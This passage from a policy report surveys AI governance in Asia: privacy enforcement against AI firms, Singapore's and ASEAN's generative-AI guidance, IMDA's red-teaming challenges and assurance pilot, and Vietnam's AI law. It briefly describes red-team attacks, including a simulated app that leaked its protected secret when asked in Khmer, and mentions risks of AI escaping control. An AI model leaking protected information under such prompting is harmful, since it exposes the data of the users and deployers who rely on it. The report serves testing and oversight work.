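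Tools for Humanity stopped scanning country by country and continued elsewhere. In the spring of 2024 it changed the product worldwide, storing people's images on their own phones and letting users have their iris codes deleted. Spain's privacy authority had just ordered it to stop, and other European regulators were investigating it, though Kenya's suspension may have added to the pressure. The payments, which were faulted in the Kenyan, Brazilian and Philippine decisions, continued in other countries.

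DeepSeek's changes mostly affected its service in South Korea, though ending the transfer of prompts to Volcano Engine may also have helped users elsewhere.

Grok is the one case in which a company announced a worldwide restriction within days. xAI first limited image tools to paying users. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, and that it would block the generation of such pictures in countries where they are illegal. The change cannot be attributed to Indonesia and Malaysia alone, because Britain's regulator had also opened an investigation by then. The EU opened one on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

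The problem continued after the announcement. In June 2026, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that an investigation had found Grok still generating and hosting pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and politicians. A month later, xAI sued the US state of Minnesota over a law on AI-generated nudes, according to *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes* (Magalhães, 2026). The lawsuit suggests that xAI had not changed its mind about the product.

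### Can privacy law govern frontier models?

The first argument for regulating frontier AI through privacy law is that the law already exists. To use a new statute instead, a government has to pass it, set up a regulator and hire staff, which took several of these countries years when they did it for data protection. Privacy authorities already have investigators, legal powers and experience with large foreign companies.

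In September 2025 Brazil's government turned the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, into a full regulatory agency, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado* (2026). AI is one of the agency's four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027. In August 2026 it fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for failing to protect children's data, more than 10,000 times its first fine, imposed three years earlier (ANPD, 2026). The TikTok case did not involve AI, but the agency has the same power to fine AI developers.

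The agency's remit is also growing beyond privacy. In 2026, under decrees that go further than the data protection law, it began monitoring AI providers over AI-generated intimate images, using information from app stores. In November it was working with the justice ministry and the federal police to check platforms' safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported. Brazil's AI bill would also give the agency a coordinating role in AI supervision.

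In the Grok case, the ANPD also did much of what AI safety specialists ask of a regulator. It tested the product itself, found that the developer's risk assessment was out of date, rejected a promise made without evidence and demanded documents showing that the safeguards worked. Inspectors can apply some of what they learn from such work on fake nudes to other kinds of AI risk.

Privacy regulators can even order a company to destroy a model. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy commission ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model that it had built with data from customers of the Korean firm Kakao Pay. Developers would have to take a regulator seriously if it could order them to delete a frontier model because of how they obtained the training data.

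Non-Western regulators are unlikely to force the deletion of a frontier model soon. Alipay's model was small and built for a single purpose from identifiable customers' records. A frontier model is trained on much of the public internet, costs a great deal to train and serves users worldwide. A court in Brasília or Manila would have to decide that the harm to its own citizens justified deleting the model for everyone, and would then need the United States or China to help enforce the order. Regulators could more realistically restrict the service in their own countries, as Brazil did with Meta.

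Fines are a weaker threat than they look. A fine of 50,000 reais a day would have cost Meta about $3.2 million over a year, or roughly ten minutes of its 2024 revenue. Brazilian law caps an ordinary fine at 50 million reais per infringement. Meta presumably complied because Brazil has 102 million active Facebook users and a long fight with its regulator would have hurt the company in other ways. A country with a small market has less bargaining power. If it insisted on compliance, it could lose access to a useful model, and the developer would barely notice the lost customers.

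The most serious limitation of using privacy law to govern AI is that a model can have dangerous capabilities without using personal data. A developer that removed every name, photograph and private detail from its training data, stored no prompts and blocked all output about real people would face little risk of action by a privacy authority, however dangerous its model was in other ways. Regulators did not design the orders against Meta, Tools for Humanity, DeepSeek and X to make models less useful to attackers, and none of the orders would have done so.

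Because real AI systems use personal data, privacy authorities have grounds to investigate them, which narrows the gap somewhat in practice. An authority can demand an impact assessment and may learn about other dangers along the way, but it could do little about them. Brazil's inspectors could order X to stop Grok from undressing people in images because each image harmed someone identifiable. If they had discovered that Grok gave good advice on making nerve gas, the data protection law would have given them no ground for an order.

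Open-weight models further limit the reach of privacy law. The ANPD's reasoning on synthetic images would cover a company that offers an open model as a service in Brazil, but not a person who runs one at home, because Brazil's law, like most privacy laws, exempts purely personal use.

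## 2024 to 2025: guidance and testing for generative AI

While privacy regulators dealt with one company at a time, Singapore and then ASEAN rewrote their voluntary advice to cover generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or code. Singapore also began organising tests of these systems.

The older guides fitted these systems badly because their advice was mainly for software that scores, sorts or predicts. Such software produces a number or a category, which a company can compare with what really happened. Our online lender, for example, could count how many good borrowers its loan model would have refused. It can't test its customer service chatbot this way, because the chatbot writes free text, may answer the same question differently the next day, and has no fixed list of correct answers. The chatbot may also describe a repayment holiday that the lender does not offer,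 an error called a hallucination. And because the lender did not train the underlying model, it can't follow the older advice to find out where the training data came from.

### Singapore's nine dimensions

Singapore's guidance on generative AI began with a discussion paper in June 2023. IMDA then consulted the public on a draft framework from 16 January to 15 March 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched the final version on 30 May, according to The Nation's *S’pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions, one of which incorporates the 2020 framework. Both frameworks are voluntary.

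The foundation's principle on accountability is that whoever controls part of a system should be responsible for that part. Cloud computing already works this way, with the provider securing the infrastructure and the customer securing the software it runs there. For AI, the developer would be responsible for the model and the lender for its chatbot. A lender that used an open-weight model would have more control and therefore more responsibility, starting with downloading the model from a reputable site in case someone had tampered with it.

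For harms with no obvious culprit, the foundation suggests indemnities and insurance, perhaps including no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already started to cover some copyright claims arising from their products. The foundation admits that the exact division of responsibility "will need to be worked out gradually".

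It also proposes that developers publish a label for each model, like those on food, describing the training data, training infrastructure, test results, safety measures, known risks, intended use and handling of users' data. These labels would help our lender choose between models if developers filled them in the same way. Governments require food labels and fix their format, whereas the foundation hopes that the industry will agree on a baseline, with official help if necessary.

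For incidents, the foundation borrows from cybersecurity, where an outside researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and the company typically has 90 days to fix it before publication. AI developers could treat safety flaws the same way. A company might also have to notify the government after a serious incident, but the foundation does not define "serious" and offers the EU AI Act's 15-day deadline only as a reference point.

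The foundation devotes two sentences to frontier models. It says that developers of models with potentially high risks, such as those that affect national security, should be more open with governments, and that policymakers could define risk thresholds above which extra oversight would apply. The EU had just settled on such a threshold, but the foundation does not propose one. It concedes that there are too few tests for dangerous capabilities and that current testing methods "fall far short" of a robust assessment.

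### ASEAN takes up the same headings

ASEAN's digital ministers met in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025 (ASEAN, 2025) and launched the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, which supplements the 2024 guide and keeps its seven principles. ASEAN arranged its recommendations under Singapore's nine headings, in the same order.

| Heading | Singapore, 2024 | What ASEAN could do, 2025 |
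|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide duties by who controls what; insure the rest | Develop a common understanding of shared responsibility |
| Data | Clarify how privacy law applies; discuss copyright openly | Pool data in the region's languages; coordinate on personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Standard "food labels" for models | Write regional guidelines; agree what developers should disclose |
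| Incident reporting | Channels for reporting flaws; a threshold for serious incidents | Agree what an incident is and how to track it |
| Testing and assurance | Independent testers, eventually with accreditation | Build regional benchmarks; list preferred tools |
| Security | Filters for unsafe prompts; forensic tools | Encourage bug hunting; share information on attacks |
| Content provenance | Watermarks and signed records of origin | Share good practice; collect real examples |
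| Safety and alignment research | Invest more; cooperate through AI safety institutes | Hold forums where researchers share their work |
| AI for public good | Wider access, training and better public services | Collect examples of responsible use; educate the public |

Singapore's and ASEAN's texts differ mainly in their audience. Singapore's advises both companies and policymakers. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out that ASEAN's recommendations are for ASEAN itself, with none for national governments. A national ministry deciding which duties to put into law would get less help from the expanded guide than from the 2024 guide, which had a chapter on national policy. The expanded guide offers governments a list of "areas to explore" together.

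ASEAN suggests that developers, cloud providers, regulators and civil society discuss shared responsibility in forums, which might then produce a voluntary framework. This framework should match international texts such as the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI.

On incident reporting, ASEAN advises governments to agree on definitions first, drawing on OECD work. It also advises them to check which incidents are covered by existing rules, such as those on data breaches, and to ask for more detail when the harm is more severe. ASEAN does not propose a deadline or a regional office to receive the reports.

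Its testing proposals are more concrete. Most published tests of language models reflect Western concerns and work best in English, so ASEAN could develop benchmarks for the region's languages and cultures. It could also agree on a list of preferred testing tools, which would help companies that sell the same chatbot in several member states avoid testing it differently for each.

Provenance is information about where content came from. A watermark is a hidden signal in an image or recording, while cryptographic provenance attaches a signed record of who made a file and how they edited it. The AI Verify Foundation noted that only the company that embeds a watermark can read it, and that people can strip the signed records from a file. ASEAN accepts that governments will probably need to back these tools with enforcement, but it limits its own role to sharing good practice and collecting examples.

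*ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025) describes the guide as a voluntary starting point for aligning members' policies. Ministers probably could not have agreed on more, but as a result the recommended next step on all four subjects is further discussion.

### One page on frontier risks

ASEAN gives most of its attention to the six present risks that the 2024 guide had already listed, such as deepfakes and fraud. Then comes a single page headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". It covers four concerns:

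- **Misuse.** Criminals could use AI to obtain dangerous information, for example on biological weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. ASEAN also puts larger-scale scams and non-consensual deepfake pornography here, although fraud and deepfakes are already on its list of present risks.
- **Loss of control.** Experts disagree about whether and when AI could escape human constraint.
- **Misalignment.** In the longer term, self-improving AI agents might pursue their goals in ways that harm people.
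- **Systemic effects.** These include job losses, threats to privacy, and the energy and water that data centres consume.

ASEAN says there is "broad consensus" that current technology cannot escape human control. This was a fair summary of expert opinion in January 2025, but incidents involving AI agents in 2026 have made it out of date.

The other, in the executive summary, is that frontier risks come from highly advanced models "but which are not widespread in ASEAN at this time". It is unclear whether this refers to the risks or the models. Juwita took it to mean the technology. On that reading, the judgement was soon outdated, because DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model three days after the ministers' meeting.

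How widely frontier models are used in Southeast Asia is a poor guide to the danger they pose there. A criminal elsewhere could use one to attack a Philippine bank even if nobody in the Philippines had access to it. Governments had better reasons to put frontier risks second, such as staff shortages and the deepfake fraud already hurting their citizens.

The page ends with a call for continued study and contains no recommendations. Elsewhere, ASEAN suggests that regional security guidelines consider frontier risks such as AI-written phishing messages and code. It also suggests that members' AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, share their work. It does not suggest that anyone in the region test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or ask its developer for the results of such tests.

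### Project Moonshot

ASEAN gives Project Moonshot as an example of a testing tool. Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's free, open-source toolkit for benchmarking and red teaming language models.

Benchmarking means giving a model a fixed set of prompts and scoring the answers. One bias benchmark, BOLD, has 23,679 prompts about professions, gender, race, religion and politics, and measures whether the tone of the model's replies is positive or negative. Moonshot's benchmarks include some from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and from the Beijing Academy of AI. The toolkit turns the scores into reports that managers without technical training can read.

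People usually do red teaming by hand, trying one attack after another until the model produces output it shouldn't. Moonshot automates much of this work with algorithms and other language models, so a company can try far more attacks than its staff could write.

A benchmark score covers only the questions in the benchmark. If our lender's chatbot gave safe answers to 980 of 1,000 standard prompts, it would score 98 per cent. But unless the lender had written a test for it, the lender still would not know whether a customer could get the chatbot to reveal someone else's balance. Automated red teaming can find such a weakness, but if it finds nothing, the chatbot may be safe or the attacks may have been too weak.

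### Red teaming in nine countries

Benchmarks suited to Asian cultures require examples of how AI models fail in those cultures, and few existed. In late 2024, IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence set out to collect some. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise in detail.

IMDA worked with one research institute or agency in each of nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In October, specialists in language, culture and society from these countries met online to decide which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants put caste first, South Koreans included physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants listed bias against the young.

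In early November, 54 of these specialists came to Singapore to test four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model from Singapore's national AI programme. The organisers hid the models' names. Participants had to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks, first in English and then in their own language. When they thought an answer was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the flag. In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

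One Singaporean asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give them suitable names. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, matching local stereotypes.

The 54 specialists flagged 2,209 answers, of which annotators accepted 1,335, or about 25 per person. The online participants flagged 3,104, and annotators accepted 1,887 (61 per cent). The results of the in-person round, by type of bias, were:

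| Type of bias | Flags accepted, English | Flags accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% of 218 | 69.6% of 352 |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% of 180 | 64.8% of 330 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% of 207 | 63.8% of 298 |
| Socio-economic | 46.2% of 145 | 66.2% of 281 |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% of 79 | 77.3% of 119 |
| All | 49.2% of 829 | 67.2% of 1,380 |

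These percentages are the share of flagged answers that annotators accepted, not the share of prompts on which a model failed. Suppose a participant sends a model 100 prompts and flags 10 answers, and the annotator accepts five. IMDA's method gives 50 per cent, although the model failed on only 5 per cent of the prompts. IMDA confuses the two measures at one point, writing that 55.6 per cent of "all prompts" on race, religion and ethnicity succeeded, when its table counts only flagged answers.

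Press coverage made a related mistake. Campaign Asia's headline, *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*, matches the share of accepted flags that were in regional languages (927 of 1,335). But that share depends on how many flags people submitted in each language, and they submitted far more in the languages they knew best.

IMDA also reported that 86.1 per cent of the accepted cases took one prompt. The scoring encouraged this, because participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point if they needed three prompts. The organisers wanted single prompts, which are easier to turn into benchmarks.

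The gap between English and the regional languages is probably real, but its size is uncertain. IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English answers, while each country's annotator judged those in its language, and they may have applied different standards. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever came first. Participants also sent different prompts to different models, so the results can't be used to rank the four models. IMDA calls its findings "indicative signals".

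The exercise showed that ordinary questions could easily get these models to produce stereotypes, which a benchmark written in the United States might well have missed. IMDA planned to build new benchmarks from the data. The participants looked only for bias, so their results don't show whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

A second round in 2026 focused more on security. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). In IMDA's most striking example, a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to break an app in English. The same app revealed its secret immediately in Khmer when asked whether it knew any special words. This is one case, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reported that IMDA's full analysis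 also found the weaknesses more pronounced in regional languages.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

AI assurance is testing and documentation meant to show others that an AI system behaves as claimed. In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The application had to be in use or about to go into use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed it. They tested the whole application rather than just the model inside it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes what they did. These are some of the pairs:

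| Deployer | Tester | Application | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Summaries of medical reports | Accuracy of the extracted facts and the follow-up advice |
| Changi Airport | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval | Chatbot for travellers | Unsafe answers; refusals of questions it should have answered |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails to wealthy clients | Invented or contradictory statements; consistency between drafts |
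| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | Content offensive to local religious, racial and cultural sensitivities |

The hospital's test was among the most careful. Its software reads a patient's reports, extracts the key facts and recommends when the patient should come back. Softserve compared the final summary with a doctor's, checked the extracted facts against a doctor's list, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the official medical guideline to see whether it led to the same recommendation. The last two checks show where a mistake arose. They also guard against misleading averages, since a summary of a colonoscopy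 can score well overall and still be useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Standard benchmarks rarely helped because public datasets don't cover specifics such as a bank's internal rules. Testers wrote their own cases, used past records or had a language model generate realistic questions.

Most testers also used a language model as a judge when there were too many answers for people to read. This is cheap and fast, but the judge can make mistakes that are hard to notice, and it may share the biases of the model under test if both come from the same family. The foundation recommends checking the judge against human experts and concludes that people remain essential at every stage. Its head, Shameek Kundu, said that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA,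 AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

Most of the tests used a few hundred cases, and many took only 50 to 100 hours of work. If an application passes 300 tests without an error, its true error rate could still be up to about 1 per cent, which is high for a hospital. Rarer failures need far more tests. Catching a failure that happens 0.01 per cent of the time, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, not the 10,000 or so that the co-founder of Guardrails AI gave in a guest article in the report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63 per cent.

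A bigger limitation is that IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. This made it easier for banks and hospitals to take part, but it means the pilot cannot show how often the applications failed, or whether any deployer fixed or withdrew one afterwards. It is evidence only of how companies that volunteered test their applications. The testing firms also had a commercial interest in some of the conclusions, such as the need for more testing and for an accreditation scheme.

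The pilot also included no organisations based in ASEAN countries other than Singapore, though Fourtitude's chatbot served Malaysian clients. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) argues more generally that assurance has developed mainly in advanced economies, which leaves many AI risks in developing countries unaddressed.

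Building on the pilot, Singapore's IMDA drafted a Starter Kit for testing applications, which at first covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. After feedback from more than 60 companies, it published version 1.0 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The pilot became a permanent "sandbox", and another 13 pairs presented their work in 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

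Testing applications is a sensible priority for a country that mostly buys its models from abroad. A Singaporean hospital can change how it uses a model even when it can't influence how the developer trained it. The foundation describes work on the safety of the models themselves as necessary but not sufficient, and it left that work to others in this pilot.

### The Responsible AI Roadmap

On 5 March 2025 ASEAN adopted the Responsible AI Roadmap, a plan for putting its principles into practice by 2030, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. Unlike the Expanded Guide, the Roadmap addresses national governments. ASEAN describes it as step-by-step guidance on the policies and regulations that members need first and on specific actions suited to each member's needs and capacity. Its priorities include training officials, improving digital infrastructure,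 building secure platforms for sharing data and involving the public.

The clearest sign of progress is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which is meant to support research and training across the region. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* lists the Roadmap among the texts that will guide the network. In Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the network, which was not yet operating, and the digital ministers also adopted the declaration in January 2026, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*.

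National results are harder to find. The statement from that January meeting, ASEAN (2026), records the completion of the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025 and its 82 approved projects. But the masterplan is a separate, older programme covering the whole digital economy, so those projects cannot be credited to the Roadmap. The ministers also welcomed a new masterplan for 2026 to 2030, which is to guide how members update their national digital strategies. Governments therefore have two regional plans ending in 2030, and can decide what to carry out under each.

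## 2025 to 2026: Vietnam passes an AI law and its neighbours draft theirs

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025 with nearly 91 per cent in favour, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) describes Vietnam as the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force.

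### How the law came about

Vietnam's science ministry issued voluntary principles for responsible AI development in June 2024. A year later the National Assembly included a chapter on AI in a law on the digital technology industry, which took effect in January 2026. The AI law repealed that chapter two months later.

Vietnam took many of the new law's concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions South Korea as a model, and Japan for the measures that support industry. Those measures take up much of the law. The state promises to build computing infrastructure and Vietnamese-language models, set up a national AI development fund, and give start-ups vouchers for computing power and data.

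Before passing the law, legislators dropped several stricter proposals, including fines based on a company's revenue and an independent national AI committee, and left the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge. *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), an October 2025 draft from the National Assembly of Vietnam, would have required foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative. The final law requires this only for some high-risk systems.

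### Three tiers and a list of prohibited acts

The government's news portal, VGP, published an English translation of the law, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law distinguishes developers from deployers, as most AI rules do, and adds the "provider", whoever puts a system on the market or into use under their own name or brand. Providers have most of the duties, whether or not they built the system.

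| Tier | Which systems | What the provider must do | How the state checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Those that could significantly harm life, health, rights or national interests | Classify the system, notify the ministry, pass a conformity assessment, manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight | Periodic inspections |
| Medium risk | Those that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Classify the system, notify the ministry, disclose and label | Reports, sample checks or independent assessments |
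| Low risk | All others | Answer the authorities' questions if something seems wrong | Only after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

Providers classify their own systems and are responsible for the accuracy of the classification. They can ask the ministry for guidance if they are unsure. The ministry can suspend a system's use or order the provider to reclassify it. Deployers adopt the provider's classification, but if they change the system in a way that creates new risks, the two must reclassify it together.

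A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the high-risk requirements before it goes into use. For some systems, a registered outside body must do the assessment. Providers of the rest can do it themselves or hire such a body.

Article 7 of Vietnam's AI law bans certain purposes and conduct rather than particular kinds of software. It prohibits using AI to systematically deceive people with simulated persons or events in ways that cause serious harm, or to exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, the elderly and ethnic minorities. It also bans disabling human oversight and training or running AI on data in breach of data protection or copyright law, so a privacy violation of this kind also violates the AI law.

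The broadest ban in Vietnam's AI law covers false content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. Vietnam is a one-party state whose officials would decide what is false, so they could apply the ban to AI-made political satire as easily as to a fraudulent video. The law exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography, which probably includes much of the police's use of AI.

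### The 46 high-risk systems

The government consulted on an implementing decree, Decree 142, from 9 February 2026, adopted it on 30 April and brought it into force the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*. The decree tied the high-risk tier to a list that did not yet exist. The prime minister's office issued the list as Decision 33 on 30 June, with effect from 15 August.

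Only systems on the list have to meet the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). In practice, then, the strictest tier of the law was empty for the first five and a half months. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) counts 46 entries:

| Sector | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Software that changes traffic signals without human approval |
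| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Software that decides who qualifies for benefits |
| Education | 3 | Automatic exam marking that counts towards official results |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Software that approves or refuses loans |
| Litigation | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public interest cases |

The list is narrower than the EU's high-risk category in some ways. It has no section on employment, so software that screens job applicants is not high-risk in Vietnam. The healthcare entries cover only robots that operate on or treat patients, so software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, as in the hospital example for ASEAN's guide, would not be on the list even though its mistakes could kill patients.

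Most of the entries apply only if the software acts without a human check. An air traffic system that issues instructions by itself is high-risk, while one that only advises a controller is not. This gives companies a reason to keep a person in the process, as the government presumably wanted, but also a reason to add someone who simply approves whatever the software recommends.

Outside certification is mandatory for only a few systems, including four in ethnic affairs and the biometric one in litigation. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lets makers of robots that take part in surgery assess their own products. It is hard to see why software that stops a benefit payment needs an independent assessor and these robots do not, though other laws on medical devices may provide the missing scrutiny.

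### Deadlines

Providers and deployers have extra time to bring systems that were running before 15 August 2026 into compliance. They must comply before 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and before 1 March 2027 in other sectors. These dates fall 18 and 12 months after the law took effect. In the meantime, the authorities can suspend a system that could cause serious harm.

Systems that go into use in the six months after 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 March 2027, whatever the sector. A bank that launched its lending software on 14 August has six months longer to comply than one that launched on 16 August.

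American industry groups have reportedly asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam's transition period already gives older systems in three sectors 18 months, so a moratorium would mainly help companies with newer products or customers in other sectors.

### Incidents, penalties and the sandbox

A "serious incident" is an event that causes or could cause significant harm to people, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, among other things. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. Decree 142 sets deadlines of 72 hours or five working days for a first report and 15 days for a follow-up, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). These deadlines are looser than the draft's, according to MLex's *Vietnam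 finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

The law provides for administrative sanctions and criminal prosecution but leaves the amounts to the government. It makes deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable, so a deployer must compensate anyone its system harms even if everyone followed the rules, and the victim does not have to prove who was at fault. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer, subject to their contract. It is exempt only if the injured person caused the harm on purpose or in cases such as force majeure.

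Companies can also test AI in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. They can use the results towards a conformity assessment or to get an exemption from some duties. Decree 142 divides the sandbox into three levels, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026).

### A bank in Hanoi

Suppose a bank in Hanoi bought a credit-scoring model from a company in Singapore and has used it in its phone app since June 2026. The model scores each applicant, and the app approves or refuses loans of up to 80 million dong (about $3,000) without a loan officer. The bank and the numbers are invented.

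The bank first has to check whether its system is on the list. Decision 33 covers lending software that makes the final decision, without independent approval by a credit officer, on loans above a threshold set by the central bank. The central bank's Circular 53, issued in October 2026, sets that threshold at 50 million dong (about $1,900), according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026). The $3,800 in the title is a daily threshold for automated payments by companies. The bank's system is therefore high-risk.

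The next step is to decide who the provider is. The bank is probably both the provider and the deployer of the lending system, because the app carries its name and it chose the score at which it refuses people. The Singaporean company is then only the developer. If the bank had bought a complete lending product under the Singaporean company's brand, that company would be the provider and would need a legal point of contact in Vietnam. It would not need an office or an authorised representative there, which are compulsory only for systems that require outside certification.

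| Task | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers they are dealing with AI, explain automated decisions, review complaints | Bank | 1 March 2027 |
| Monitor the system continuously, let staff override it, install an emergency cut-off | Bank | 1 March 2027 |
| Classify the system and notify the ministry | Provider | Before 1 September 2027 |
| Manage risks, compile the technical file, complete the conformity assessment | Provider | Before 1 September 2027 |
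| Name a contact in Vietnam | Singaporean company, if it is the provider | Before 1 September 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | Bank and Singaporean company | Within 72 hours or five working days |

The March deadlines come from Circular 53, which took effect on 15 November 2026. The circular requires continuous monitoring and staff with enough authority and skill to overrule the software, according to VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026). Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026) lists the duties to notify customers and explain decisions. A February draft had given banks until September 2027, the same date as the AI law, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. The final version moved the date six months earlier, so a bank that follows only the AI law's timetable will miss a deadline.

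If the bank is the provider, it will struggle to do all this alone, because the technical file has to cover how the developer trained and tested the model, which only the Singaporean company knows. The purchase contract should therefore give the bank access to this information. The law does not require a company to reveal source code or detailed algorithms to meet its duty to account for a system. But inspectors investigating a violation or an incident can demand training data and system logs, which the Singaporean company may not want to hand over.

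If the app refuses an applicant because it has confused two people with the same name, the applicant can complain, and the bank must have a person review the decision. The review settles the complaint as far as the bank is concerned. By contrast, the data protection laws of Brazil and South Africa do not guarantee a human reviewer. The right to human review appears to apply to any automated decision, including a refusal of a loan below the 50 million dong threshold.

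Suppose the Singaporean company updates the model and the new version underestimates the incomes of self-employed people. The bank wrongly refuses 2,000 of them, and each pays 5 million dong extra to borrow elsewhere, for a total of 10 billion dong, or about $380,000. If a court accepts this extra cost as damage, the bank has to pay it even if it followed every rule. It can ask the Singaporean company to reimburse it, but if their contract limits the company's liability to 3 billion dong, the bank loses the other 7 billion. Under Circular 53, the bank also cannot avoid its responsibility to customers by blaming a third party's output.

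The bank could leave the high-risk tier by letting the software decide only loans under 50 million dong, or by having an officer approve each loan. The first option would leave the smallest borrowers, often the poorest, with the least protection. For the second, the word "independent" in Decision 33 suggests that an officer who signs whatever the software recommends would not be enough, which makes the rule tighter than the older data protection clauses on "solely" automated decisions.

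For now the rule probably affects few banks. An executive at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people still check its loan approvals and that staff are still involved in payments at most banks. Circular 53 sets the conditions for banks that want to automate further. Before AI can make payments, customers must sign an agreement that limits the amount per transaction and per day, and the circular caps an individual's total at 100 million dong a day.

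### What the law does about general-purpose models

Vietnam copied much from the EU but left out its rules for general-purpose models. In Vietnam's law these models appear only as something the state will build, fund or encourage. The law sets no computing threshold and does not require models to be tested for dangerous abilities before release. Decree 142 applies the risk tiers to AI systems, and to models only when they are part of a particular system, as index.vn notes.

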